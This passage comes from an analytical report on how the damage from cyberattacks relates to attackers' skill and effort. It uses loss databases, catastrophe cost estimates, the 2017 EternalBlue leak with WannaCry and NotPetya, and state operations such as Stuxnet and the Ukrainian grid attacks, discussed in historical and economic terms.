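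The Advisen data that Eling and colleagues used already contain about 620 malicious losses above $1.1 million. If the lower ceiling is roughly right for attacks on single companies, most of the more-than-proportional growth in damage from those attacks may already be over. Attacks that spread through many companies have a higher ceiling, and a more skilled attacker might raise it further.

### Whether attacks are becoming more damaging

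Attacks have become much more common, but researchers disagree about whether each one does more damage. Incidents entered the Advisen database more than two years, on average, after someone first noticed them. After correcting for this delay, Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades. They also tested whether the whole distribution of losses had shifted. Malicious losses in Advisen became larger after 2018, but the SAS data showed no change after 2003. They concluded that severity had not changed significantly overall, partly because small losses had become more numerous.

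The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses the same Advisen database but reaches a very different conclusion. It finds that the median loss rose 15-fold between 2008 and 2024, from $190,000 to $2.9 million after adjusting for inflation. The 90th-percentile loss rose almost fivefold, to $28.5 million.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because Cyentia's data include four more years of ransomware, and the median ransomware loss rose 20-fold over Cyentia's study period. Cyentia also tracked particular points in the distribution, whereas Eling and colleagues looked for a break in the whole distribution. The insurance data support a smaller rise. Verizon found that the median claim grew by 80 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 23 per cent.

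Some large losses have become much smaller. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the loss that a tenth of incidents exceeded fell from $221 million to $7.4 million for break-ins that didn't involve ransomware. For retailers it fell from $147 million to $6 million. Cyentia suspects that chip-and-PIN cards and stricter rules for handling card data limited how much thieves could steal. If so, better defences lowered the whole damage curve for retailers.

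The largest insurance losses jumped in 2023, but this is weak evidence that better exploits did more damage. Verizon notes that attackers used a surge of zero-days that year in widespread ransomware campaigns. However, the 2023 data also contain more than twice as many claims with large deductibles on "excess" policies, which pay out only after a company has used up its main cover. The jump could therefore reflect a change in which losses insurers recorded.

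### Catastrophes that hit many victims

Records of losses at individual companies don't show the total cost of an attack that hits thousands of them. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compiles public cost estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes between 1998 and 2024, extending Johansmeyer's earlier list of 21. It includes only events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. The threshold is below $1 billion in order to include two more events. The requirement for a significant number of victims excludes cases such as the $1.4 billion breach at the credit agency Equifax.

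The estimates add up to about $356 billion. Two worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for 41 per cent of that, and events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82 per cent. The average catastrophe cost $14.8 billion, and no event since 2009 has cost that much. NotPetya, which many people call the costliest cyberattack in history, cost an estimated $13 billion.

These figures are very weak, as Johansmeyer acknowledges, but taken at face value they mean that catastrophes became rarer and smaller while attackers became more professional. Many of the figures come from popular articles and company blogs that don't explain their methods. Ten events have either a single estimate or several nearly identical ones that may share an origin. Johansmeyer calls the estimate for the oldest event, the Chernobyl virus of 1998, "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Halstead and Righetti of GovAI also doubt the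 damage figures.

The most important source is mi2g, a security firm that published no methodology and that critics accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer relied on its figures to choose or support the estimates for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57 per cent of the total. Published estimates for MyDoom alone range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion. Using the lowest published estimate for all four would cut the 24-event total by about $100 billion. The years up to 2004 would still account for three quarters of the remainder, so the decline doesn't depend on those choices. But the decline could still be false if all the early estimates are inflated. It is hard to believe that SoBig, an email worm, did more than five times the damage of NotPetya, which destroyed data at large companies around the world.

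Some recent figures may be too low. The $1.6 billion figure for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American payment processor, is its parent company's forecast of its own costs. It leaves out losses at the hospitals and pharmacies that depended on the service. Estimates for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer used the White House's estimate of $10 billion ($13 billion in 2025 dollars) rather than either extreme.

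Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes about $40 billion of the damage to state attackers. Three events in the main dataset add up to almost exactly that amount: NotPetya, the WannaCry worm of 2017, and Yaha, a worm that arose from the conflict between India and Pakistan in 2002 and 2003. More than half of the $40 billion comes from Yaha, which has only one published damage estimate.

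If those are the three events, the average state catastrophe cost $13.3 billion, slightly less than the average for all 24. This comparison is a poor test of whether state resources matter, because it mixes periods with very different defences. WannaCry and NotPetya are only two of the seven events in the dataset since 2009, but they caused 74 per cent of the damage from those events. States did much more damage than other attackers once defences had improved, though two attacks within two months of each other are a very small sample.

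Johansmeyer concludes that the economy can absorb cyber catastrophes. Cyber catastrophe losses over 27 years total only slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024, and *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts that year's natural disaster losses almost twice as high. Johansmeyer also argues that cyber damage is naturally limited because it is easier to reverse than storm damage, which crews have to repair at tens of thousands of separate sites. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers like those of the past could cause trillion-dollar losses. It is less reassuring about more capable attackers, who might be able to make recovery harder. The largest loss in a short record is also a poor guide to the largest possible loss when the distribution of losses has a heavy tail.

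### Whom an attack hits and who attacks

One explanation for the huge differences in damage is that they depend more on the victim than on the attacker. Large companies certainly lose more. The Cyentia Institute gives these figures for incidents at companies of different sizes:

| Victim's annual revenue | Median loss | Loss that 5% of incidents exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
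| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

Companies in the top group have at least 100 times the revenue of those in the bottom group. Their median loss is about six times as large, so the elasticity of the median loss with respect to revenue is at most 0.4. Their extreme loss is 29 times as large, so its elasticity is at most about 0.7. Extreme losses therefore increase more with the victim's size than median losses do, but still less than in proportion to it.

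Insurance claims also show larger losses at larger companies. In Verizon's data, the median loss was $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. Among the costliest 2.5 per cent of claims in each group, the larger companies' losses were 22 times those of the smaller ones. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) examined 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Companies with revenue of $2 billion or more made only 2 per cent of these claims, but 56 of the 122 that reached $5 million. An attacker who learns to break into large companies can therefore do much more damage without doing anything new once inside.

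But company size leaves most of the variation in losses unexplained. Among companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, the extreme loss in Cyentia's table is about 120 times the median, a far bigger gap than that between the median losses of the smallest and largest companies. Part of the variation comes from what the attacker does. In one common fraud, a criminal tricks a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account, and can steal no more at once than the invoice is worth. Stopping production can cost far more. Verizon found that business interruption appeared in about 10 per cent of claims but made up about 22 per cent of losses.

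The size of a loss also depends on how the victim responds. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined the 103 largest losses from 2015 to 2019, which totaled $18 billion. The median loss was $109 million where there were signs of a botched response, compared with $39 million in the other cases.

This study also records who was behind each event, which is unusual. State-affiliated groups caused one in five of the losses but 43 per cent of the damage, so their average loss was about three times that of everyone else. NotPetya accounted for $3.5 billion, and without it the state-affiliated share falls to about 30 per cent. States may do more damage because they are more skilled, because they choose different victims, or because some of them want to destroy things rather than make money. The study included only very large losses, so it can't show how often state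 attackers cause little or no damage.

Many of these huge losses didn't require rare skills. Attackers used stolen passwords or similar methods in 46 of the 103 events, and 22 involved publicly known vulnerabilities that victims could have patched. The value of the access seems to have mattered more than how hard it was to get. The Cyentia Institute's later *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents affecting several organisations. Insiders or outside partners caused or contributed to 34 of them, which accounted for 99 per cent of the recorded losses.

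Accidents provide a stronger test because they involve no attacker. In the SAS data that Eling and colleagues studied, the median loss from negligence was $2.7 million, more than twice the $1.2 million from malicious incidents. In the Advisen data, the median malicious loss was slightly larger, at $150,000 compared with $120,000 for negligence. The involvement of an attacker therefore made surprisingly little difference to the typical recorded loss, although the two kinds of incident may affect different companies and systems.

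The clearest example is the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Johansmeyer puts the cost at $1.7 billion, closer to the low end of published estimates, which run up to $5.4 billion, from the cyber risk analysis company Parametrix. Johansmeyer rejected the higher figure largely because it conflicted with insurers' estimates of their own losses. Even at $1.7 billion, the outage is the costliest event in the dataset since 2017. It cost slightly more than the attack on Change Healthcare, whose recorded cost is probably too low.

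CrowdStrike did this damage by mistake because it could already change software on a vast number of important computers at once, an ability an attacker would need great skill to obtain. The outage shows how much damage depends on reach, but it doesn't show that skill is unimportant, since skill may be what gives an attacker that reach. An attacker with the same access could also do worse than crash machines. NotPetya destroyed data on purpose and, on Johansmeyer's figures, cost almost eight times as much as the outage.

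Some of the most extreme insurance losses also involve software suppliers. Verizon groups malicious code in suppliers' software with bugs that cause serious outages. These incidents made up 2 per cent of claims, but their median loss was about three times the overall median, and the top 2.5 per cent exceeded $100 million. Some of those claims reached the limit of the insurance policy, so the real losses were larger.

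### What the records leave out

None of these datasets can directly show how damage changes with attackers' skill, because they rarely record how skilled the attacker was. The Cyentia Institute notes that the public filings behind its data usually don't identify the attacker. Some databases do, including one from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, which records the attacker and motive behind publicly attributed attacks since 2014. But a name or motive is only a rough guide to skill, because a state agency may use a stolen password against a careless victim, and a criminal may buy a sophisticated exploit.

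Adjusting for the victim's size doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because better attackers may choose larger and better defended victims. If they do, some of the extra damage at large companies is due to the attackers' skill. To separate the effects of skill and victim size, researchers would need to compare attackers of different skill against similar victims at about the same time.

The recorded sums are also incomplete. Cyentia's figures mostly cover direct costs, such as responding to the incident, lost revenue and lawsuits. Verizon's include only losses that insurance policies cover, and leave out claims for losses below the deductible. For NotPetya, Cyentia's 2020 study found $3.5 billion of losses at individual companies, about a third of the White House's estimate for the whole attack. Losses that spread beyond the original victim are the most likely to be missing, so the records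 probably understate the damage from attacks with the widest reach.

Espionage losses are even harder to count. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, but spies try to go undetected, and a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. When it does notice, its accounts may show the cost of the investigation but not what a stolen design is worth to a foreign competitor. The Cyentia Institute attributes a plateau in reported incidents after 2013 partly to attackers becoming more discreet. The most skilled spies therefore have the smallest share of their damage recorded, so these datasets understate how much damage increases with skill.

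## What happened when top-grade attack tools leaked

Computer worms allow a rough comparison of attackers' capabilities with the damage they cause, which loss records don't. Researchers know or suspect who released most of the major worms, roughly how many machines each infected and, in a few cases, how much work went into them. In April 2017, a group published some of the best attack tools in the world, giving anyone with an internet connection exploits that very few people could have written.

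### More work, fewer machines

Halstead and Righetti collected infection counts for nearly all of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's dataset. They took labour estimates for three of the worms from a 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues, which covered malicious software written from 1975 onwards. Halstead and Righetti estimated the labour range for WannaCry themselves, assuming that one to five hackers worked for three to five months.

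| Worm | Year | Likely attacker | Effort | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Individual (OC1–OC2) | No estimate | About 100,000 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Individual (OC1–OC2) | 2 person-weeks | About 50 million |
| MyDoom | January 2004 | Probably an individual (OC1–OC2) | 8 person-months | About 500,000 |
| Sasser | 2004 | Individual (OC1–OC2) | 2 person-months | 500,000 to 1 million |
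| Conficker | 2008 | Criminal group (OC3) | No estimate | About 10 million |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | North Korea (OC4) | 3 to 25 person-months, plus the exploit | About 230,000 |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Russia (OC5) | No estimate | About 670,000 |

The levels in brackets describe the most that each attacker could do, not the size of the particular operation.

In the table, MyDoom took about 16 times as much work as ILOVEYOU and infected a hundredth as many machines, which gives an elasticity of about −1.7. The extra work can't have made MyDoom spread less, because its author could have stopped after two weeks. Something else must have changed between 2000 and 2004, and even more between 2004 and 2017.

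Much of the change was in defences. Most early worms spread by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that caught more than 90 per cent of unwanted messages by the following year. If it caught worms at the same rate, a worm had to send ten times as many emails to reach the same number of inboxes. Microsoft also began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it made updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5 to 90 per cent.

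Patching on that scale can stop a worm altogether. Suppose each infected machine infects five others when 95 per cent of machines lack the patch. If only 10 per cent lack it, each infected machine infects about 0.5 others on average, so the outbreak dies out.

Calleja and colleagues' figures fit this account. The average effort needed to write each piece of malware in their sample rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018. Later programs may have taken more effort partly because they did more things, but getting past better defences also takes more code.

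Defences don't explain the whole gap between ILOVEYOU and MyDoom, because Microsoft's changes had barely begun in January 2004. The worms' creators also had different aims. ILOVEYOU corrupted documents on the machines it infected, while MyDoom built a botnet to flood a few companies' websites, and half a million machines may have been enough for that. The infection counts are also rough. Halstead and Righetti put the SoBig worm of 2003 at more than a million infections in one passage and tens of millions in another.

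The number of infections is also a poor guide to damage. Conficker infected about ten million machines, more than ten times as many as WannaCry and NotPetya together, but its owners never used it for a major attack. They feared prosecution because it had spread so far and drawn so much attention from security researchers.

So the table is of very little use for judging how much skill or effort mattered in any one year. The events of 2017 are much more useful.

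### From spying tool to worm

EternalBlue, the best known of the leaked tools, exploited a flaw in an old file-sharing component of Windows. According to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. EternalBlue was easily an elite exploit, because it gave the attacker the highest level of control over a machine and could be used against about 400 million computers before a patch existed.

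The NSA had EternalBlue by 2012 at the latest and used it to spy for at least five years. At some point a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the tools.

WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each machine, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines on the same network and at random addresses across the internet. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered a web address that the worm was checking for, which turned out to be a kill switch. Once the address existed, the worm stopped encrypting files on newly infected machines, and the damage slowed sharply.

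NotPetya followed on 27 June, about ten weeks after the leak. Russian military hackers had broken into an accounting program that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used, and they sent the worm out through it. Inside each company's network, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit. It also used a freely available tool to collect passwords, which let it into machines that already had the patch. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files, even by paying.

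The leak is an imperfect test of skill. Many users had installed the patch by the time the tools became public, so the worms show what an elite exploit can do against a flaw that defenders already know about. A zero-day of the same quality would have had more victims. The tools also reached everyone at once in a single leak, so there is no group of attackers without them to compare against.

### What the two worms cost

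*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) is the most careful study of NotPetya's cost. It covers eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the worm hit, the only ones with usable data in a search of company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles. Together, the eight reported costs of $1.8 billion, mostly from lost sales and rebuilding their systems. The drug company Merck lost about $670 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million.

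Crosignani and colleagues then looked at 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared their profits before and after the attack with those of firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to a victim. The customers' yearly operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points of total assets, about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies the worm had hit. The suppliers suffered no clear loss, and neither did the customers' own customers.

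These losses total $9.1 billion. Halstead and Righetti think the figure could be too high or too low. Some of the lost business went to competitors, so society lost less than the affected firms did. But the study leaves out governments, hospitals and Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections. Allowing for Ukraine would raise the total to about $17 billion. The list of direct victims is probably incomplete too, since the Cyentia Institute's 2020 study counted $3.5 billion in losses at individual companies.

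A cruder method gives a much lower world total of about $2.6 billion. It takes the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP, or about $560 million, divides that by 500,000 infected machines, and adjusts for income in other countries. But the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time, and the number of machines comes from one anonymous expert. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion. That agrees with the White House's figure, for which no public calculation exists.

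The estimates for WannaCry are less reliable. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti treat this as an upper limit, because WannaCry did less harm to each machine. They also scaled up from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, and got roughly $1 billion for the world. The British health department estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million, more than 15 times as high, so the scaled-up figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

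North Korea gained almost nothing from WannaCry, whose payment addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in the payment system. Even at the low damage estimate, the worm did $4,000 of damage for every dollar it took in, a far higher ratio than that of spam's cost to spammers' income.

The two worms also allow a rare comparison of attackers who differed in skill but used the same exploit at nearly the same time. Experts described NotPetya as sophisticated and well tested, while WannaCry was full of errors. NotPetya infected about three times as many machines and did between 2.5 and 10 times as much damage. Skill may account for part of this, but the attackers' aims also differed. An attacker who wants a ransom has a reason to leave files recoverable that an attacker trying to cripple a country lacks.

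NotPetya also did far more damage to some victims than to others. The advertising company WPP had more assets than FedEx but lost only about $15 million, less than 4% of FedEx's loss, partly because its computer systems weren't fully connected. Among the victims' customers, profits fell only at those with fewer than five suppliers in the victim's industry. An attacker's skill determines neither how a victim's systems are connected nor how many suppliers its customers have, and both could shift the damage by billions of dollars.

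### How much worse it could have been

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to either worm could have raised the damage to about $100 billion. WannaCry's developers could have left out the kill switch, and NotPetya's developers could have made it spread between networks, as WannaCry did, instead of only within them. Exploiting a vulnerability that had no patch would also have let either worm reach many more machines, but that would have required much more than a modest change.

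The simplest calculation assumes that WannaCry kept spreading at its early rate and that each infection cost the same. The number of infected machines was doubling about every 1.2 hours, so it would have grown tenfold in four more hours. After eight more hours, the worm would have infected 24 million machines and done about $210 billion of damage. After 13 more hours, it would have run out of vulnerable machines and done almost $4 trillion of damage.

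Halstead and Righetti don't believe those figures, for good reasons. A worm slows down as it runs out of new victims, and defenders disconnect their systems once they hear about it. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest does much less further harm. And once engineers know how to clean one million machines, they can use the same methods on the next hundred million.

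Two more rough estimates of worldwide damage come from scaling up NotPetya's effects on Ukraine. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that the worm cost the country 0.5 per cent of GDP, and the same share of world GDP would be about $408 billion. A Ukrainian official also said that the worm destroyed about 5 per cent of the country's computers. Replacing 5 per cent of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, but their inputs multiply to $50 billion.) The replacement estimate leaves out lost business, which was most of the cost for several of NotPetya's victims.

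The insurance market Lloyd's reached similar figures in 2019 by a different method. It considered a hypothetical worm that spread by email and locked between about 30 million and 73 million computers, and estimated the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion. The mildest version infects about 45 times as many machines as NotPetya did but causes only about 8.5 times the damage, which implies an elasticity of damage with respect to infections of about 0.6. This compares a hypothetical attack with a real one, but it supports the view that damage grows more slowly than the number of infected machines.

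Even so, a figure near $100 billion means that a little more care could have greatly increased the damage. Suppose that fixing WannaCry's mistakes had taken 10% more work and raised the damage from $4 billion to $100 billion. The elasticity of damage with respect to effort would then have been above 30 over that range. Economic theory predicts a steep section like this in the damage curve for attacks on widely used software.

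It's less clear that the attackers lacked skill. NotPetya's developers could probably have made it spread further and chose not to. WannaCry's kill switch may have been a blunder, but its developers may also have wanted some control over the worm, or released it by accident before they had finished. The $100 billion figure is therefore an estimate of the damage an attacker with the same tools and fewer scruples could have done in 2017. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and security has improved further since, so the same worm would do much less damage today.

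### Missing skill or a tool with nothing left to lose

The Shadow Brokers' leak may have led to worms so quickly because it gave Russia, North Korea or both exploits they lacked the skill to write. Alternatively, they may already have had similar exploits but considered them too valuable to use in a worm.

Using an exploit in a worm usually ruins it, which security people call "burning" the exploit. EternalBlue had given the NSA at least five years of spying, and brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. At those prices, the $250,000 that WannaCry earned wouldn't have covered the loss of an exploit the attackers had developed themselves. But a leaked exploit for a flaw that already had a patch was losing value every day, so an attacker gave up almost nothing by using it.

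Halstead and Righetti aren't sure which explanation is right, though they think Russia could probably write elite exploits and North Korea probably couldn't. The timing suggests the answer differs between the two worms. In February 2017, security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could lock files but not spread. North Korea then added the leaked exploit and released the worm within a month of the leak. The group seems to have had everything it needed except the exploit, which was the hardest part.

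Russia, by contrast, might well have attacked Ukraine with some version of NotPetya even without the leak, though the leak probably made the attack much worse. Its hackers had started work on NotPetya by December 2016, four months before the leak, although they may have obtained the NSA's tools privately in February 2017. They could also spread it through the hijacked accounting program and with stolen passwords, neither of which depended on those tools.

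These explanations have different implications for what happens when attackers improve. If attackers lacked skill, damage jumps when one becomes able to write an elite exploit, and each new attacker who can do so adds to the danger. If they were reluctant to lose an exploit by using it, some attackers can already write one and are holding back. They would become more dangerous only if exploits became so plentiful and easy to obtain that losing one hardly mattered. Better tools for writing exploits would give more attackers the skill and also make exploits more plentiful, so either explanation gives reason to expect more worms. Both also imply that elite exploits were scarce in 2017, even for states.

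### Whether the exploit was the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti go further and argue that writing an elite exploit is much harder than all the other work on a destructive worm put together. Their best evidence is that the only major worms in the dataset since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared within weeks of the one occasion when such exploits became free. Prices also support their argument. Criminals sell the part of a worm that locks or wipes files for about $1,000, while the exploit costs at least a thousand times as much. If individual hackers could write elite exploits, there would be so many for sale that the price would collapse.

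The labour estimates support the claim less strongly. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many people worked on EternalBlue, so Halstead and Righetti try one, three and five people working for a year, or 12 to 60 person-months. With their middle figures, the exploit took 36 person-months and the rest of WannaCry 12, so getting the exploit from a leak removes three quarters of the work and lets the same staff build four times as many worms. With other combinations of their figures, the exploit accounts for between a third and 95 per cent of the work. Counting months probably understates the exploit's importance, because ordinary programmers might not produce an EternalBlue even with five years of work.

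Elite exploits weren't always necessary. Halstead and Righetti count only five of the 17 worms as using one, and ILOVEYOU, which spread by persuading people to open an attachment, infected more machines than those five combined. Sasser did use one, and Calleja and colleagues estimate that the whole worm took two person-months to develop. Elite exploits became the bottleneck only after defenders had closed the easier routes, and even then attackers could find ways to do without one. Reviewers of Halstead and Righetti's study suggested several, including worms that combine many weaker exploits and worms that infect visitors to a popular website.

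The strongest evidence against the bottleneck thesis is that states made both worms, even though EternalBlue was publicly available from 14 April 2017. Halstead and Righetti think it very likely that some individual hackers would release a destructive worm if they could. If one in 10,000 of the 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals had been able and willing to do so in time, there should have been one to ten more attacks like WannaCry, but there were none. North Korea's many errors also suggest that the work remaining after a team has the exploit is hard even for a state.

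One possible reason is a lack of time. Someone working alone from the day of the leak would have needed at least three months, and perhaps two years, to match WannaCry. By then most of the vulnerable machines would have been patched. The two states had teams, and both had started before the leak. On this reading, the exploit was the main obstacle, but only attackers with enough staff and a head start could use it before most machines were patched. Some individuals might have managed it if the vulnerability had stayed unpatched for a year.

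Another worm, EternalRocks, also supports this view. It appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, while WannaCry used two. Some observers thought it was more complex than WannaCry, but it carried nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after journalists noticed it. If one person made it, then at least one lone hacker could build such a worm but didn't want to do harm. However, nobody knows how many people made it or how skilled they were.

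The failure of lone hackers in 2017 would be less reassuring if such hackers had AI that could write elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti point out that the same AI would probably be good at writing the rest of the worm, because both tasks depend on general programming ability. It would therefore also make the remaining steps easier, which seem to be what stopped individuals in 2017.

NotPetya also complicates any simple link between skill and damage, because its authors didn't intend much of what it did. They wanted to hurt Ukraine. It reached the rest of the world because multinational companies had offices there, and in Maersk's case the way in was a single computer with the accounting program on it. It hit companies in Russia too. On the available figures, Ukraine lost about $560 million, while the eight foreign companies and their customers lost $9.1 billion. About 94 per cent of that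 total therefore fell outside the country that Russia was attacking. (Ukrainian incomes were far lower, so the loss in dollars understates how much Ukrainians suffered.)

Chance also mattered. Maersk nearly lost all its data, and one vital backup survived only because a power cut in Ghana had taken the machine offline shortly before the worm arrived. More skilful attackers might have kept NotPetya inside Ukraine and done a small fraction of the damage. WannaCry would probably have done far more damage in the hands of a more skilful team, which would have removed the kill switch. Skill can therefore increase or reduce damage, depending on whether the attacker wants to spread harm or contain it.

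## What the most skilled state attackers have achieved

Russia's military hackers spent about six months preparing NotPetya. States have spent years on other operations, some of them against a single plant. As far as anyone can measure, those operations did far less damage than NotPetya, so it seems that damage does not always grow with skill and effort.

### Years of preparation, hours of disruption

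| Operation | Preparation | Apparent aim | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | About 5 years | Secretly damage Iran's uranium centrifuges | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges damaged | Delay of under 3 months |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | 19 months | Black out part of western Ukraine | 230,000 people without power | 6 hours |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | 31 months | Black out part of Kyiv and damage equipment | One substation offline, no lasting damage | 75 minutes |
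| SolarWinds, 2020 | At least 6 months | Spy on governments and companies | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies breached | About 9 months undetected |
| Viasat, 2022 | Unknown | Cut Ukrainian communications during the invasion | Tens of thousands of satellite modems disabled | Days to weeks |
| Bank Sepah and Nobitex, 2025 | Unknown | Disrupt Iranian military finance | Bank data reportedly erased, $90 million destroyed | Permanent for the $90 million |

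The figures for Ukraine's grid come from Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which studies five disruptive Russian operations and draws on interviews in Ukraine and forensic reports. Maschmeyer attributes both grid attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

Sandworm began the 2015 attack by sending emails to employees of Ukrainian energy companies in May 2014. The group took about five months to find a way into the grid's control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them. In December 2015 the hackers disconnected about 30 substations, then deleted data on the companies' computers to slow repairs. Staff switched to manual control and restored the power within six hours. The outage affected less than 1 per cent of the population.

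Sandworm then spent another year preparing an automated attack on a substation near Kyiv. In theory, its software could have caused days of outages and physically damaged equipment, but the hackers had got some network addresses wrong. Grid staff had also learned from the previous year's attack and restored the power in 75 minutes.

The 2016 attack cut off much more power at once than the 2015 attack, although Maschmeyer concludes that the extra year of work produced a weaker attack. Maschmeyer's figures, combined with Ukraine's population, imply that the country lost roughly 60 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2015 and up to 250 in 2016. Preparation took about 60 per cent longer for the 2016 attack, so the elasticity with respect to preparation time is about 3 for electricity lost and about −3 for the length of the outage. We therefore can't determine the returns to effort from these two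 attacks. The economic damage was tiny both times, partly because the 2016 outage came around midnight.

Russia's best-known cyberattack of 2022 came about an hour before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers broke into the network that managed satellite modems for the American company Viasat and sent commands that made the modems unusable. Viasat said several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. Operators could also no longer remotely monitor about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating power. It's unclear how much the attack hampered Ukraine's army, which had other ways to communicate.

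Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, a paper for a conference at MIT and Harvard, that the rest of Russia's opening cyber campaign was limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly. Later attacks mostly had little effect, and Russian hackers turned to gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes.

In June 2025, during Israel's 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, hackers reportedly erased data at Iran's Bank Sepah, disrupting the Revolutionary Guards' payroll and disabling cash machines. The next day they drained $90 million from Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange, and sent it to addresses from which nobody, including the hackers, can retrieve it. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both attacks to Israel, which has not acknowledged them.

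In January 2026, Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived for an operation against Venezuela's president. Bahrami and colleagues count the outage as a cyber operation that worked on schedule, but note that the special forces were decisive.

### What Stuxnet cost and what it bought

Stuxnet is the only one of these operations whose cost researchers have studied in detail. The United States and Israel designed the worm to sabotage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant whose computers had no connection to the internet. It used four zero-days, which the computer scientist Bellovin took as a sign in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that its makers had many more in reserve.

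They also needed a spy inside the plant at Natanz. The CIA and Mossad asked the Dutch for help in 2004, according to a Yahoo report that Slashdot's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the US-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* reproduces. Three years later, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic brought the worm into the plant. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, estimated early on that it had damaged more than 1,000 centrifuges. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz.

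*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) analysed the costs and benefits of the Stuxnet attack for both sides. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, according to the summary in Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017). Yet the attack set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. The spending figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Cluley's *Stuxnet* discusses a press claim that the worm cost about a billion dollars.

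The attack may still have been worth the money. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers probably spent. A state may therefore keep spending on skill even after each extra dollar adds little physical damage.

Stuxnet disguised its damage as ordinary reliability problems, and Langner estimated that well over half of its development cost went into hiding the attack (quoted in Schneier 2013, *More on Stuxnet*). A saboteur who didn't mind being noticed could have avoided that expense, so dividing Stuxnet's damage by its budget understates what the same skill could have destroyed.

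In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyberattacks give strong countries slightly more power over weak ones. Lindsay argued that turning a hack into a weapon is so complicated that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume. Others saw Stuxnet as proof that cyberattacks would let weak countries threaten strong ones.

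Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserved study because it achieved physical effects through computers, which many states want to do. That is a good reason to study it, but one operation can't show how damage changes with skill. To learn that, researchers would need to know what the same team could have done with half or twice the budget.

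### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains the modest results with what he calls the "subversive trilemma". Hackers work secretly through systems that belong to someone else, and a victim who discovers them can usually remove them. They want speed (a short time from starting work to having an effect), intensity (severe effects on many targets) and control (over both the hacked systems and the consequences), but improving one tends to weaken the others. Rushing leaves less time to study the target, spreading to more machines makes discovery more likely, and avoiding mistakes or unintended victims takes time and limits the attack's reach.

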